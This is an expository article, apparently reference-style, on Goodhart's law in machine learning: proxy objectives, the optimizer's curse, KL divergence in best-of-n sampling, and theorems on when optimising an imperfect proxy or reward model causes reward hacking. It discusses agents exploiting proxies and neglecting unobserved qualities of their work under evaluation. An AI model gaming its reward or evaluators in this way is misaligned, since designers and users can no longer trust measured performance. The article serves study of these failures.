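# Goodhart failures when the true objective is unknown, and whether comparisons can prevent them

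## Goodhart failures, unknown objectives and the kinds of comparison

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become a less useful guide once people aim for it. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked of British monetary policy in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when the authorities use them for control. The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. The law matters in machine learning because engineers routinely train systems to score well on a measurable proxy for what they want, and training can search for high scores far more thoroughly than a central bank could.

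Goodhart failures are worst when nobody can specify the true objective that the proxy stands for. A designer with an exact formula for what she wants could optimise it directly, but designers of systems that drive cars or answer questions have no such formula. Many of them try to infer one, often from comparisons, which are judgements that one thing is better than another. Researchers disagree about whether optimisation must go wrong in this situation and whether comparisons can prevent it, partly because they use the same few terms for different things.

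### The true objective and its stand-ins

Suppose a school wants its pupils to understand mathematics. Their understanding is the true objective, which is what the designer or user wants maximised. The school cannot observe understanding directly, so it optimises exam marks instead. The marks are a proxy, a measurable or learned stand-in for the true objective.

Teachers at the school may disagree about what understanding consists of. One may mean the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, while another may mean what pupils still know five years later. Both accounts fit everything the school has said and done so far, so each is a candidate objective. The school can list more candidates, but the list may still omit the right one. Statisticians use the term "realizability" for the assumption that the list includes it.

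OpenAI describes the same arrangement in a post on the mathematics of its training. The company wants to optimise how helpful or accurate an answer is, but a person has to check the answer carefully to find that out. It therefore trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict people's preferences, and uses the predictions as the proxy. In the post, OpenAI treats human preferences as the true objective, but concedes that they too can miss what people care about.

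Measuring a Goodhart failure requires a true objective to compare against, and experimenters usually stipulate one. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then tracked the gold score while optimising the smaller models' scores. Outside such experiments, there is no gold score to track.

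### Four variants

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort the failures by mechanism.

In *regressional* Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise. For example, the pupil with the top mark on a mathematics test is probably good at the subject, but was probably also lucky that day.

*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when selection pushes into a region where the relationship between proxy and objective observed in ordinary cases no longer holds. Garrabrant's earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy* uses height as a proxy for basketball skill. Tall people tend to play better, but the tallest man on record, Robert Wadlow, stood 8 feet 11 inches and needed leg braces to walk.

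A *causal* Goodhart failure occurs when an intervention itself breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. For example, a teacher who changes the marks in the register raises the measure without teaching the students anything.

In *adversarial* Goodhart failures, another agent with its own goals exploits the fact that decisions depend on the measure, as when a pupil cheats in an exam.

A single feature can lead to more than one of these failures, as Gao and colleagues illustrate with the length of a chatbot's answers. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well past the point where length helps, which is an extremal failure. If length and quality are correlated only because informative answers are both long and good, selecting for length yields longer answers that are no more informative, which is a causal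 failure. Gao and colleagues did not expect their experiments to capture adversarial failures, because they thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate the proxy, and they cautioned against extrapolating their results to systems that can.

Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional variant unavoidable because any inexact measure must diverge from the goal at the extremes. The claim is sound, but it concerns the variant that *Goodhart Taxonomy* rates as by far the most benign. A reply to that post, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, objects that the original law hardly seems to have been about the regressional effect, and that any definition broad enough to include it is very broad. The objection has some force, because if every overestimate is a Goodhart failure, then Goodhart failures are certain and often harmless.

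### Disappointment, overoptimisation and loss below baseline

Three outcomes need separate names. Disappointment means that the chosen option is worth less than the proxy predicted, although it may still be the best available. Overoptimisation means that further optimisation of the proxy lowers the true value. Loss below baseline means that the optimised policy (the rule that determines what a system does in each situation) is worth less than the baseline policy from which optimisation started.

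An example shows how far the first can occur without the other two. The school tries 100 lesson plans. Each plan's true value V is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so an average plan has a value of 0. Its trial mark M equals V plus an error Z, drawn independently from the same distribution. The school adopts the plan with the highest mark.

Variances add, so the marks have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 standard normal draws is about 2.5 on average, which puts the best mark at about 2.5 × 1.41 ≈ 3.5. To find what a plan with mark m is worth, one can use the formula that Gao and colleagues give for the regressional case, which here reduces to

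average V, given M = m: m × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(Z)) = m/2.

The winning plan has a mark of about 3.5 but is worth about 1.8, so the school will get about 1.8 less than the mark suggested. It still chose correctly. The runner-up, with a mark of about 3.0, is worth about 1.5 on average, and a plan picked at random is worth 0. If the school had known the true values, it would have obtained about 2.5. The errors in the marks therefore reduce what it gets, but no other way of choosing by these marks would do better.

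In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) gave this effect its name in decision analysis. They showed that a decision-maker who takes estimates at face value and picks the highest should expect to be disappointed because of that selection, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their example, which the reference entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three alternatives are all worth exactly zero and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the decision-maker's average disappointment is also 0.85.

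Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates by Bayesian methods before acting on them. For the lesson plans, this means halving every mark. The halved marks are calibrated, meaning that they are correct on average at each predicted level, so the disappointment disappears. Halving every mark doesn't change their order, so the choice stays the same.

The correction can change the order of the plans when some errors are larger than others. Suppose one plan has a mark of 3 from a single class, with an error variance of 1, and another has a mark of 2.5 from many classes, with an error variance of 0.25. The formula values the first at 1.5 and the second at 2.0, so the school should take the plan with the lower mark. *Goodhart Taxonomy* advises choosing the option with the largest proxy value when regressional error is the only problem. That advice is right when errors are equal in size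 but can fail otherwise. The correction also requires the school to know how widely values and errors vary. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* withdraws an earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning fully defeats even the regressional variant.

Overoptimisation does not occur among the lesson plans. With normal errors, a higher mark always means a higher expected value, so a school that tried 1,000 plans would do better on average than one that tried 100. This can fail if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score first rose and then fell as they optimised the proxy. They inferred that something other than well-behaved noise was at work, most likely the extremal variant. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) take the law to predict such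 a critical point, beyond which more optimisation does damage.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking in terms of loss below baseline. Under its definition, the proxy must correlate with the true reward over the situations and actions that the baseline policy produces, and optimising the proxy must leave the true reward lower than it is under the baseline policy. Without the first condition, optimising the exact opposite of the true reward would count as reward hacking, even though that opposite was never a reasonable proxy. The second condition ensures that a mediocre result does not count as a hack merely because a better one was possible.

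One case Laidlaw and colleagues study is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars help regulate a larger number of human drivers. The true objective is low total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. Under ordinary human driving, the two correlate well. When they trained a policy on the proxy alone, the correlation broke down and the true reward fell below the baseline policy's.

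Other writers use different criteria. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) counts a proxy as hackable if it and the true reward rank any pair of policies in opposite orders. The marks for the lesson plans are hackable by this definition, since on average they misorder a quarter of the 4,950 pairs among 100 plans. Yet the plan with the highest mark is still the right one to adopt. Mateusz's criterion in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* is more permissive. The result must fall short of expectation, and learning this must show us that we should have acted differently. A school that learns its marks run high has no reason to switch plans, so its disappointment does not qualify.

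A proof that a proxy is hackable is therefore only weak evidence that using it will do harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats proxies as a source of serious risk, but it similarly concedes that the mechanisms in Manheim and Garrabrant's list do not imply that every proxy becomes harmful, or that stronger optimisation always lowers performance on the target.

### Optimisation pressure

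Optimisation pressure is how far a search moves from the baseline policy. For the lesson plans, one can measure it by counting the options searched. When a language model learns by reinforcement, its behaviour changes through many small adjustments and there is nothing as easy to count, so researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead.

The baseline policy gives each output y a probability π₀(y), and the optimised policy gives it π(y). The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the outputs that the optimised policy produces. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the optimised policy concentrates on outputs that were rare under the baseline. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If a designer keeps only a set of outputs with a combined baseline probability of 1%, each becomes 100 times as likely, and the divergence is log 100, about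 4.6 nats.

The simplest way to optimise a proxy is best-of-n sampling: draw n outputs from the baseline policy and keep the one with the highest proxy score. The school's search was a best-of-100. For this method the divergence has a formula,

KL = log n − (n−1)/n,

which for n = 100 gives 4.6 − 1.0, or about 3.6 nats.

We can replace each output's proxy score with its percentile u among the baseline policy's outputs, which is uniform between 0 and 1 for a single draw. The best of n draws falls below u with probability uⁿ, so its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, compared with 1 for a single draw. The logarithm of the ratio of these densities is log n + (n−1) log u. For the best draw, log u averages −1/n, so the log ratio averages log n − (n−1)/n.

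Best-of-n sampling moves away from the original policy slowly, because the distance grows with the logarithm of n. OpenAI reports that in settings such as summarisation, reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall, and that best-of-n would need an n of about 60,000 to go as far.

The formula holds exactly only if no two draws can tie. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that in general it is an upper bound. The paper's counterexample to equality has two equally likely outcomes, one better than the other. In that case the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.7 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly accurate when the same output is unlikely to turn up twice, as with long answers from a language model and a modest n.

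A KL divergence figure in nats should also be reported with the method that produced it. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to make the same progress, and they advise against using it to compare methods. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting the proxy score or the true score, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding few nats.

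Within a single method, KL divergence does help to distinguish overoptimisation from a fall below the baseline. For best-of-n sampling, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with the curve R = d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and α and β are positive constants that depend on the reward model. The initial policy scores 0. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where overoptimisation begins, and returns to 0 at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence. If the curve holds that far out, further optimisation between these two points lowers the gold score, but the policy still scores higher than the initial one.

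### Three things called comparison

Writers who propose to deal with an unknown objective by "comparing" may have any of three procedures in mind.

A designer can weigh several candidate objectives inside one optimiser. Suppose the school thinks there is a 60% chance that understanding means the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and a 40% chance that it means long-term retention. Lesson plan A scores 10 on problems and 0 on retention, while plan B scores 6 and 5. The weighted averages are 6.0 for A and 5.6 for B, so an optimiser that averages picks A. An optimiser that goes by the worst case picks B, because B's lowest score is 5 and A's is 0. Neither calculation requires further human input once the candidates and their weights are set.

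Checking the candidate objectives against each other is a different exercise. The designer takes the plan that is best for one objective and sees how it does on the other. Plan A, the best for problem-solving, is worthless for retention, whereas plan B, the best for retention, does tolerably well on problem-solving. The school learns how much the two objectives conflict, and where, without assuming that either is the true one, but this comparison alone doesn't determine which plan to choose.

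Someone can also ask a judge, who may be a person, a group or another model, which of two outputs or two candidate models is better, instead of comparing objectives. The outputs may be two answers to the same question, while candidate models are whole trained systems that the designer could deploy. A verdict on two answers concerns only those answers, but a verdict on two candidate models concerns everything they would do, most of which the judge will never have seen.

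The usual way to turn a judge's choices into a proxy is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each item i has a hidden score rᵢ and that the chance of preferring one item to another grows with the difference between their scores:

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ)).

The formula predicts that a judge will prefer an answer that scores 1 higher than another 73% of the time. To train a reward model, engineers adjust its scores to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible. The online book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls the formula a useful approximation of human preferences that often works well, and points out that only differences between scores matter. Adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, so nobody can tell from the choices alone whether the better of two answers is any good. Gao and colleagues had to choose a zero point,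 and they used the average score of the initial policy.

### Five positions

On whether an unknown objective dooms optimisation, and on what would help, the main positions are these:

1. An imperfect proxy is bound to fail under enough optimisation, which is why Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, call for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI.
2. Averaging over candidate objectives is enough, or so *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* argues, as long as the average properly reflects all of the designer's uncertainty and knowledge.
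3. Averaging needs caution on top of it, for instance the approach of *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which trains a policy against a whole set of plausible proxies.
4. There is no true objective to miss, and designers can only compare the candidates they infer with other inferred candidates, which is the view of *Goodhart: Endgame*.
5. People can teach a system the objective without ever writing it down, by saying which of two candidate models is better.

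## The case that an imperfect proxy will fail

Several theorems support the claim that an imperfect proxy will fail under enough optimisation. Different theorems cover proxies that leave out something that matters, rank some policies in the wrong order, or measure the right thing with error. They also vary in how bad an outcome they prove, and each depends on assumptions that a real proxy may not satisfy.

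### Proxies that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose proxy counts only some of them. The person prefers more of every attribute, but limited resources prevent them all from rising together. Each attribute also has a fixed minimum. The robot changes the world step by step until the proxy can go no higher.

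If this process settles, every attribute that the proxy omits ends up at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could still reduce an omitted attribute further and use the freed resources to increase one that the proxy includes. The result isn't necessarily bad, since the omitted attributes might matter little.

The paper's main theorem gives a condition under which optimising an incomplete proxy is harmful. For every level of true value, the feasible states worth at least that much must form a compact set. Loosely, this means that a large enough change in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worth less than that level. Under this condition, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes the true value below any given level, provided that the minimum for an omitted attribute is low enough. If the condition fails, this guarantee of harm does not hold for at least one incomplete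 proxy.

The main step of the proof is to fix a level of true value u and consider only the feasible states worth at least u. These states form a compact set, so one of them has the highest proxy score. The robot can exceed that score by slightly reducing an attribute the proxy omits, but any feasible state with a higher score must be worth less than u. A robot that keeps raising the proxy therefore ends up in states worth less than u.

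The condition typically holds because of diminishing returns. It holds if values and costs add up across attributes, unit costs stay above some positive amount, and the value gained per unit of resource shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows.

Suppose a school has up to ten hours a week to divide between problem-solving (a hours) and revision of old material (b hours). The true value is ln a + ln b, so each extra hour of either is worth less than the last. The exam tests only problem-solving, so the proxy is a. The school starts with three hours of each and optimises the proxy:

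| Hours (a, b) | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 3 | 2.2 |
| (7, 3) | 7 | 3.0 |
| (9, 1) | 9 | 2.2 |
| (9.9, 0.1) | 9.9 | 0.0 |

The first step uses idle hours, so the proxy and the true value rise together until the timetable reaches (7, 3). Overoptimisation begins there, because every extra hour of problem-solving now comes out of revision. Beyond (9, 1) the true value is below its baseline, and it falls without limit as b approaches zero, because ln b does. The school never reaches the best timetable, (5, 5), which is worth 3.2.

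Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same pattern in a model of a content recommender. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the proxy includes only two of these. Optimisation eventually leaves the true value lower than at the start, whichever two are included.

### When omission does harm

The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that the compactness condition is too weak in one respect and too strong in another.

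The condition is too weak because it doesn't ensure that the omitted attributes can fall far enough to do harm. It still holds if the school must provide at least two hours of revision, but the proxy then leads to (8, 2), which is worth 2.8. That is less than the school had at (7, 3), but more than the 2.2 it started with.

The condition is too strong because it excludes every true objective that limits how bad things can get. If the school's true values were squeezed into the range between 0 and 1 without changing their order, the condition would fail, but optimizing the proxy would still take the school past the same peak to the same bad timetables.

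Neth proposes two replacements. One of them, *Minimal Balance*, holds if every feasible state with the highest true value keeps some omitted feature above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then never achieves the best possible result, though it could still improve greatly on the baseline.

*Actual Balance*, the stronger condition, holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum today and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. Full optimisation drives omitted features to their minimums, so when the condition holds, the result is worse than today's state. For the school, Actual Balance holds exactly when the minimum for revision is less than one hour, because a timetable of (9, 1) is worth the same as (3, 3).

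Actual Balance requires only that some states are better than others, so someone who doubts that value has a precise numerical scale can accept it. But it comes close to assuming what the argument needs to prove. Once we grant that severely reducing some omitted feature would be worse than the status quo, the main thing left to show is that the optimiser will reduce it that far. We have to check whether the condition holds in each case by looking at which features a given proxy omits and how low they can fall. The theorem also concerns the long run, and Neth acknowledges that it doesn't show how soon the harm arrives.

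### Protecting what the proxy omits, or changing the proxy

One of the remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to stop the robot from changing the omitted attributes. If the school fixes revision at three hours and then maximises problem-solving, it stops at (7, 3), its best result so far. They admit that it is difficult to make a robot leave alone a large set of attributes that nobody has listed.

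The other remedy is to update the proxy as the world changes. At (7, 3), one more hour of revision is worth about 1/3 and one more hour of problem-solving about 1/7. The school should switch its proxy to revision and let the optimiser move hours back until it reaches (5, 5), where both are worth the same. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such updates produce steady improvement if the proxy always counts the attributes that currently matter most and the robot moves slowly enough for people to keep up. They can guarantee convergence to the best state by combining these updates with protection of the omitted attributes.

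The guarantee of steady improvement also requires the robot to be efficient, which means it reduces an omitted attribute only in order to increase a counted one. A wasteful robot might cut a lot of revision time for a tiny gain in problem-solving. The only safe policy against the worst such robot is to switch it off immediately.

Neth objects that a designer who could follow this procedure would hardly need a proxy. She would have to measure every feature and know how much each one matters at the moment, which requires measuring the true value. He prefers the weaker rule of stopping when things visibly get worse. This rule only requires her to tell whether things are getting better or worse, but it doesn't guarantee any improvement.

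### Proxies that misorder policies

A proxy can include everything that matters and still give it the wrong weights. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* covers every such error by comparing how rewards rank policies. It calls a pair of rewards *unhackable* on a set of policies if they never rank two of those policies in opposite orders. The definition allows ties, so an unhackable proxy may rate two policies as equal when the true reward does not, but it never reverses their order.

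The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1. If the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, the pair of proxy and true reward is unhackable, as checking all eight possible sets of rooms shows. If the proxy counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 but is worth twice as much.

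This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. For example, a policy that cleans the attic with a probability of 90% and does nothing else scores 0.9 on both the true reward and the proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom. A policy that always cleans the kitchen scores 0 on that proxy but 1 on the true reward, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* proves that this happens in general. Its theorem applies to environments with finitely many states and actions, and to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning that it includes some policy along with every sufficiently slight variation of that policy. Two rewards are unhackable on such a set only if one of them gives every policy the same value or both rank all policies identically.

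The reason is geometric. A policy's value is the sum, over all situations and actions, of the reward for each one times how often the policy encounters it, with later visits counting for less. A reward function is then an arrow in the space of these visit counts, and moving along the arrow increases the value. If the arrows for the proxy and the true reward point in different directions, some step raises the proxy value and lowers the true value. An open set of policies has room for a small step in every direction, so it contains two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite order. Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't prevent this, because they also form a set with room in every direction.

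On a finite set of policies, the step that causes the disagreement may not be possible. The paper argues that every reward on such a set has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. The proof gradually rotates the true reward's arrow until it is about to reverse the order of some pair of policies. The pair is tied at that point, which the definition of unhackability permits.

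*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that this proof also needs to assume that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. Suppose there are only two policies, and the true reward ranks one above the other. A proxy that ranks them the same way is equivalent to the true reward, one that ties them is constant, and one that reverses them is hackable, so the proxy described in the theorem does not exist. The theorem holds once the extra assumption is added.

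The existence result gives little help to a designer who doesn't know the true objective, since the proof constructs the safe proxy from the true reward. But the impossibility result doesn't show that her proxy will cause harm either, since even the harmless marks for the lesson plans were hackable. The paper itself calls its definition arguably too strict. An optimiser is unlikely to find a policy that scores badly on the proxy but happens to be excellent on the true objective, so a reversal involving such a policy matters little. The paper also cites an experiment by Pan and colleagues, which found reward hacking in five of nine settings with flawed proxies. The theorem about open sets doesn't prove the loss below baseline that Laidlaw and colleagues require for reward hacking.

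*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the argument to optimisers that have the right reward but plan with an inaccurate model of how their environment responds. If some policy in the set can be varied slightly in every direction, some pairs of policies will again almost inevitably be ranked in the wrong order. For finite policy sets, the conditions that guarantee a safe imperfect proxy do not guarantee a safe imperfect model.

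Even a slight error in a proxy can mislead an optimiser that maximises it fully. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the proxy gives a small reward to an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a means to a terminal goal. Moving to the terminal goal earns a large reward M, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state, so its average reward is low. Staying at the instrumental goal earns an average proxy reward of M/20, so a policy that maximises the average stays there indefinitely. This is one constructed environment, and the damage depends on its long delays, but it shows that a small error in the reward does not guarantee a small loss.

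### Errors with thin and heavy tails

The theorems about misordered policies treat all errors alike. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) instead model the proxy as the goal plus a random error. They study how often the error takes extreme values and what happens to the goal among the options with the highest proxy scores.

Suppose that, before seeing a lesson plan's mark, a school thinks the plan is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0. If the mark is m, its error is m − 1 if the plan is worth 1 and m if the plan is worth 0. The ratio of the first error's probability density to the second's shows how strongly the mark favours the plan being worth 1.

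| Distribution of errors | Ratio at a mark of 3 | Ratio at a mark of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 12 | about 10⁴³ |
| Exponential, rate 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Power law, density proportional to x⁻³·⁵ | 4.1 | 1.04 |

If errors follow a normal distribution, an error of 100 is far rarer than an error of 99, so the higher the mark, the stronger the evidence that the plan is better. The expected true value keeps rising with the proxy, as it did for the school's 100 lesson plans. If errors follow an exponential distribution, further increases in the mark add no evidence. If they follow a power law, which has a heavy tail, errors of 99 and 100 are about equally common. An extremely high mark then gives almost no information about the plan, and the school would do about as well by picking one at random.

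El-Mhamdi and Hoang obtain matching results for a goal whose value is spread evenly between 0 and 1. With exponential errors, the goal's expected value rises and then stays level, however strict the selection becomes. With power-law errors, it rises and then falls sharply to the average of an unselected option, so overoptimisation removes the gain but leaves the chosen option no worse, on average, than a random draw.

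The decline can begin early even when the proxy correlates closely with the goal. For heavy-tailed errors of this kind, selecting more narrowly than a threshold that depends on that correlation may be counterproductive. A correlation of 0.9 would justify selecting no more narrowly than the top 49%, and a correlation of 0.99 no more narrowly than the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

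Whether a proxy fails at extreme scores depends on whether the goal or the error is more likely to produce them. Heavy-tailed errors are harmless if the goal has a much heavier tail, because an extremely high score then probably comes from an extremely good option, and the proxy becomes more reliable as scores rise.

### What a KL penalty can prevent

Engineers often try to limit reward hacking with a penalty on the KL divergence from the baseline policy. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) reports a result by Kwa and colleagues that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, there is always a policy with an arbitrarily high proxy reward, a low penalty and a low true reward.

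For example, suppose that the proxy's error on a baseline output exceeds t with probability 1/t², for any t above 1, and is independent of true value. An error above one million then occurs once in a trillion outputs. Consider a policy that copies the baseline 99.9% of the time and otherwise produces an output with such an error. Its average proxy score is more than 1,000 points higher, but its KL divergence from the baseline is only about 0.02 nats. Its average true value does not change, because outputs with large errors are no better or worse on average than others.

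If the errors followed a standard normal distribution, the same change would require a KL divergence of about 500 million nats, and any sensible penalty would prevent it, but when the errors are heavy-tailed, the penalty does almost nothing to prevent it. Kwa and colleagues show that such a policy exists, not that training will find it. Training may not find it because an output that turns up once in a trillion draws may never be sampled.

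### When the error depends on the goal

The results so far mostly assume, for mathematical convenience, that the error is independent of the goal. But real proxies often make their worst mistakes on particular kinds of options. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when the error depends on the goal, optimisation can be infinitely harmful. In their example, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is heavier for worse options. As optimisation gets stronger, the highest scores increasingly come from very bad options with very large errors, and the expected value of the goal falls without limit. Checking only the average and variance of the error would not reveal the problem.

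Majka and El-Mhamdi examine dependence more systematically. When the goal and the error are jointly normal with means of zero, the expected goal among options with a proxy score above m is approximately

m × (Var(G) + Cov) / (Var(G) + Var(error) + 2 Cov),

where G is the goal and Cov is the covariance between the goal and the error. They prove that the expected goal keeps rising if it varies more than the error does. They call this case benign, because the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected options fades to zero but the goal still improves.

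A guarantee requires the condition about variances. If the goal has a variance of 1, the error has a variance of 4 and their covariance is −1.5, the multiplier is −0.25. Selecting on the proxy then lowers the goal from the start, even though neither the goal nor the error is heavy-tailed. But this proxy is negatively correlated with the goal before any optimisation, so few designers would choose it if they had any data on the correlation.

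Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a heavy-tailed case in which large errors go with low values of the goal. The goal can't be negative, and as selection becomes stricter, its average falls from its pre-selection baseline of 1 towards 0. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the tail of the error is lighter. With one setting of their tail parameter, the expected goal shrinks in proportion to 1/m², and with a lighter tail, in proportion to 1/m⁴. So one can't predict the damage from the weight of the tail without knowing how the error and the goal are related. In the workshop paper *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi look for the source of such relationships in causal structure, such as a hidden factor that affects both the error and the goal.

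The tail theorems show that serious failure is possible, but not that it is typical, because it is an open question how often real proxies have heavy-tailed errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that systems that change their own environment are prone to such errors, and they simulate a recommender whose designers underestimate how much exposure changes a user's tastes. Across 100,000 randomly drawn settings of the algorithm, the proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the setting with the highest proxy score scored 986 on the goal, while the best setting scored 56,539. They do not consider this toy model compelling evidence about practice, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for empirical work on which tasks produce heavy tails.

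### Recent claims of inevitability

Some recent papers go further and describe reward hacking as inevitable. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies best-of-n sampling and related ways of choosing between a finished model's answers. It presents the familiar rise and fall of the true reward as inevitable for a broad class of these methods.

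Their theorem is weaker than that description. They prove that, as selection becomes stronger, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. It may therefore rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. They define only the second case as reward hacking, which corresponds to overoptimisation. In the first case there is neither overoptimisation nor a loss below baseline. A designer needs information about the true reward to know which case she faces.

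The theorem also appears to need a further condition. Khalaf and colleagues state it for any bounded, non-negative true reward, but a simple case contradicts it. Suppose that an answer is worth 1 if its proxy score lies between the 50th and 90th percentiles or above the 99.9th, and 0 otherwise. Under best-of-n sampling, the expected true reward is

0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

The expected true reward under best-of-n is 0.40 for a single draw, rises to 0.61 at n = 3, falls to about 0.05 at n = 45 and climbs back to 0.63 at n = 1,000, so it changes direction twice. For best-of-n, requiring the true reward to change direction at most once as the proxy score increases rules out such cases. But a designer who doesn't know the true objective has no obvious way to check whether this condition holds.

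In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) return to the problem of omission by adapting an economic model of employees who neglect tasks their employer can't measure. In their version, an AI agent divides limited effort among several qualities of its work, but the evaluators observe only some of them. The agent's behaviour reflects partly the evaluation and partly the designer's real objective. They prove that the agent puts too little effort into the unobserved qualities, which leaves the designer worse off than the best use of the same effort would.

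The shortfall may be small. Suppose that two qualities matter equally, that the evaluators observe only one of them, and that e units of effort produce a quality of √e. With ten units, the best division is five each, for a total quality of 4.5. If the evaluation and the real objective influence the agent equally, it spends eight units on the observed quality and two on the other, for a total of 4.2, about 5% below the best. If only the evaluation influences the agent, it spends all ten units on the observed quality, and the total falls to 3.2. The axioms don't determine how strongly the evaluation influences the agent, so they don't determine how large the shortfall is.

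Wang and Huang thus prove that the agent falls short of the ideal. Their model has no baseline policy to compare the agent with, and an agent that neglects some qualities could still be far more useful than no agent. Even this result requires the best plan to put some effort into every quality, an assumption they treat as optional. If the best plan spends the whole budget on one observed quality, the agent can do the same and there is no shortfall.

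They also argue that the problem grows as agents acquire tools, because tools interact. If each tool and each pair of tools adds at least one quality worth checking, ten tools create at least 55 qualities and 100 tools create at least 5,050. Evaluators who can check five qualities per tool would cover at most 91% of them with ten tools and at most 10% with 100. The arithmetic is correct, but it does not support their conclusion that hacking becomes more severe without bound. The new qualities may matter little, and the proof of the original shortfall does not show that the loss increases as coverage falls.

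Maier and colleagues offer the broadest argument. They point out that training produces a model that only approximates even a perfectly specified objective. The model may be unable to represent the ideal solution, the training data are finite, and the training algorithm stops before it finds the optimum. Misspecifying the objective adds a further gap. They argue that because nobody can describe the total gap mathematically, nobody can distinguish it from the gaps that lead to collapse in the tail theorems or predict the breaking point. They consider it plausible that strong optimisation leads to severe failure by default.

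It is hard to dispute that every proxy is imperfect, but not every gap between a proxy and the true objective makes optimisation more dangerous. Maier and colleagues give stopping early as an example of a training error, yet it reduces the optimisation pressure on the proxy. They also note that, of the three training errors, only the one from finite data changes the objective that the model is trained on. An unknown gap is also a weak reason to expect failure by default. The same theorems include cases in which the true value keeps rising, levels off or returns to the baseline, and not knowing the gap doesn't show that the worst case is the most likely. It is still a reason not to rely on continued improvement when a fall below the baseline would be irreversible.

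## The case for averaging over candidate objectives

A designer who does not know the true objective can assign a probability to each of several candidates and have the optimiser maximise their weighted average. Stuart Armstrong (2019) argues in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* that no Goodhart problem remains if this average properly accounts for all of the designer's uncertainty. Most of the theorems about imperfect proxies do not directly contradict him, because they concern an optimiser that treats its proxy as the true objective.

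### A proxy that includes the designer's doubts

Armstrong contrasts AI systems with the usual setting for Goodhart's law, in which one person works for another. A company's owner and her manager both know roughly what she wants, but success is hard to measure, so she rewards him for the share price. A subtler target would only give him more room to misbehave, because he knows the business better than she does and has goals of his own. An AI system, on Armstrong's account, has no goals apart from the objective its designers give it. The designers can't define what they want, but they can give the system an objective too complicated for anyone to check. That objective can include their best attempt at a definition and a description of how that attempt is likely to be wrong. This argument assumes that training produces a system with the specified objective.

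His example is a robot that loses 1 point for every turn it takes to reach a flag. The shortest route runs over a baby, so the designer adds a 100-point penalty for hitting the baby. The robot now steers around the baby and smashes some vases, which the designer also valued but forgot to mention. If she added a penalty for breaking vases, the robot would then damage something else she had forgotten to include.

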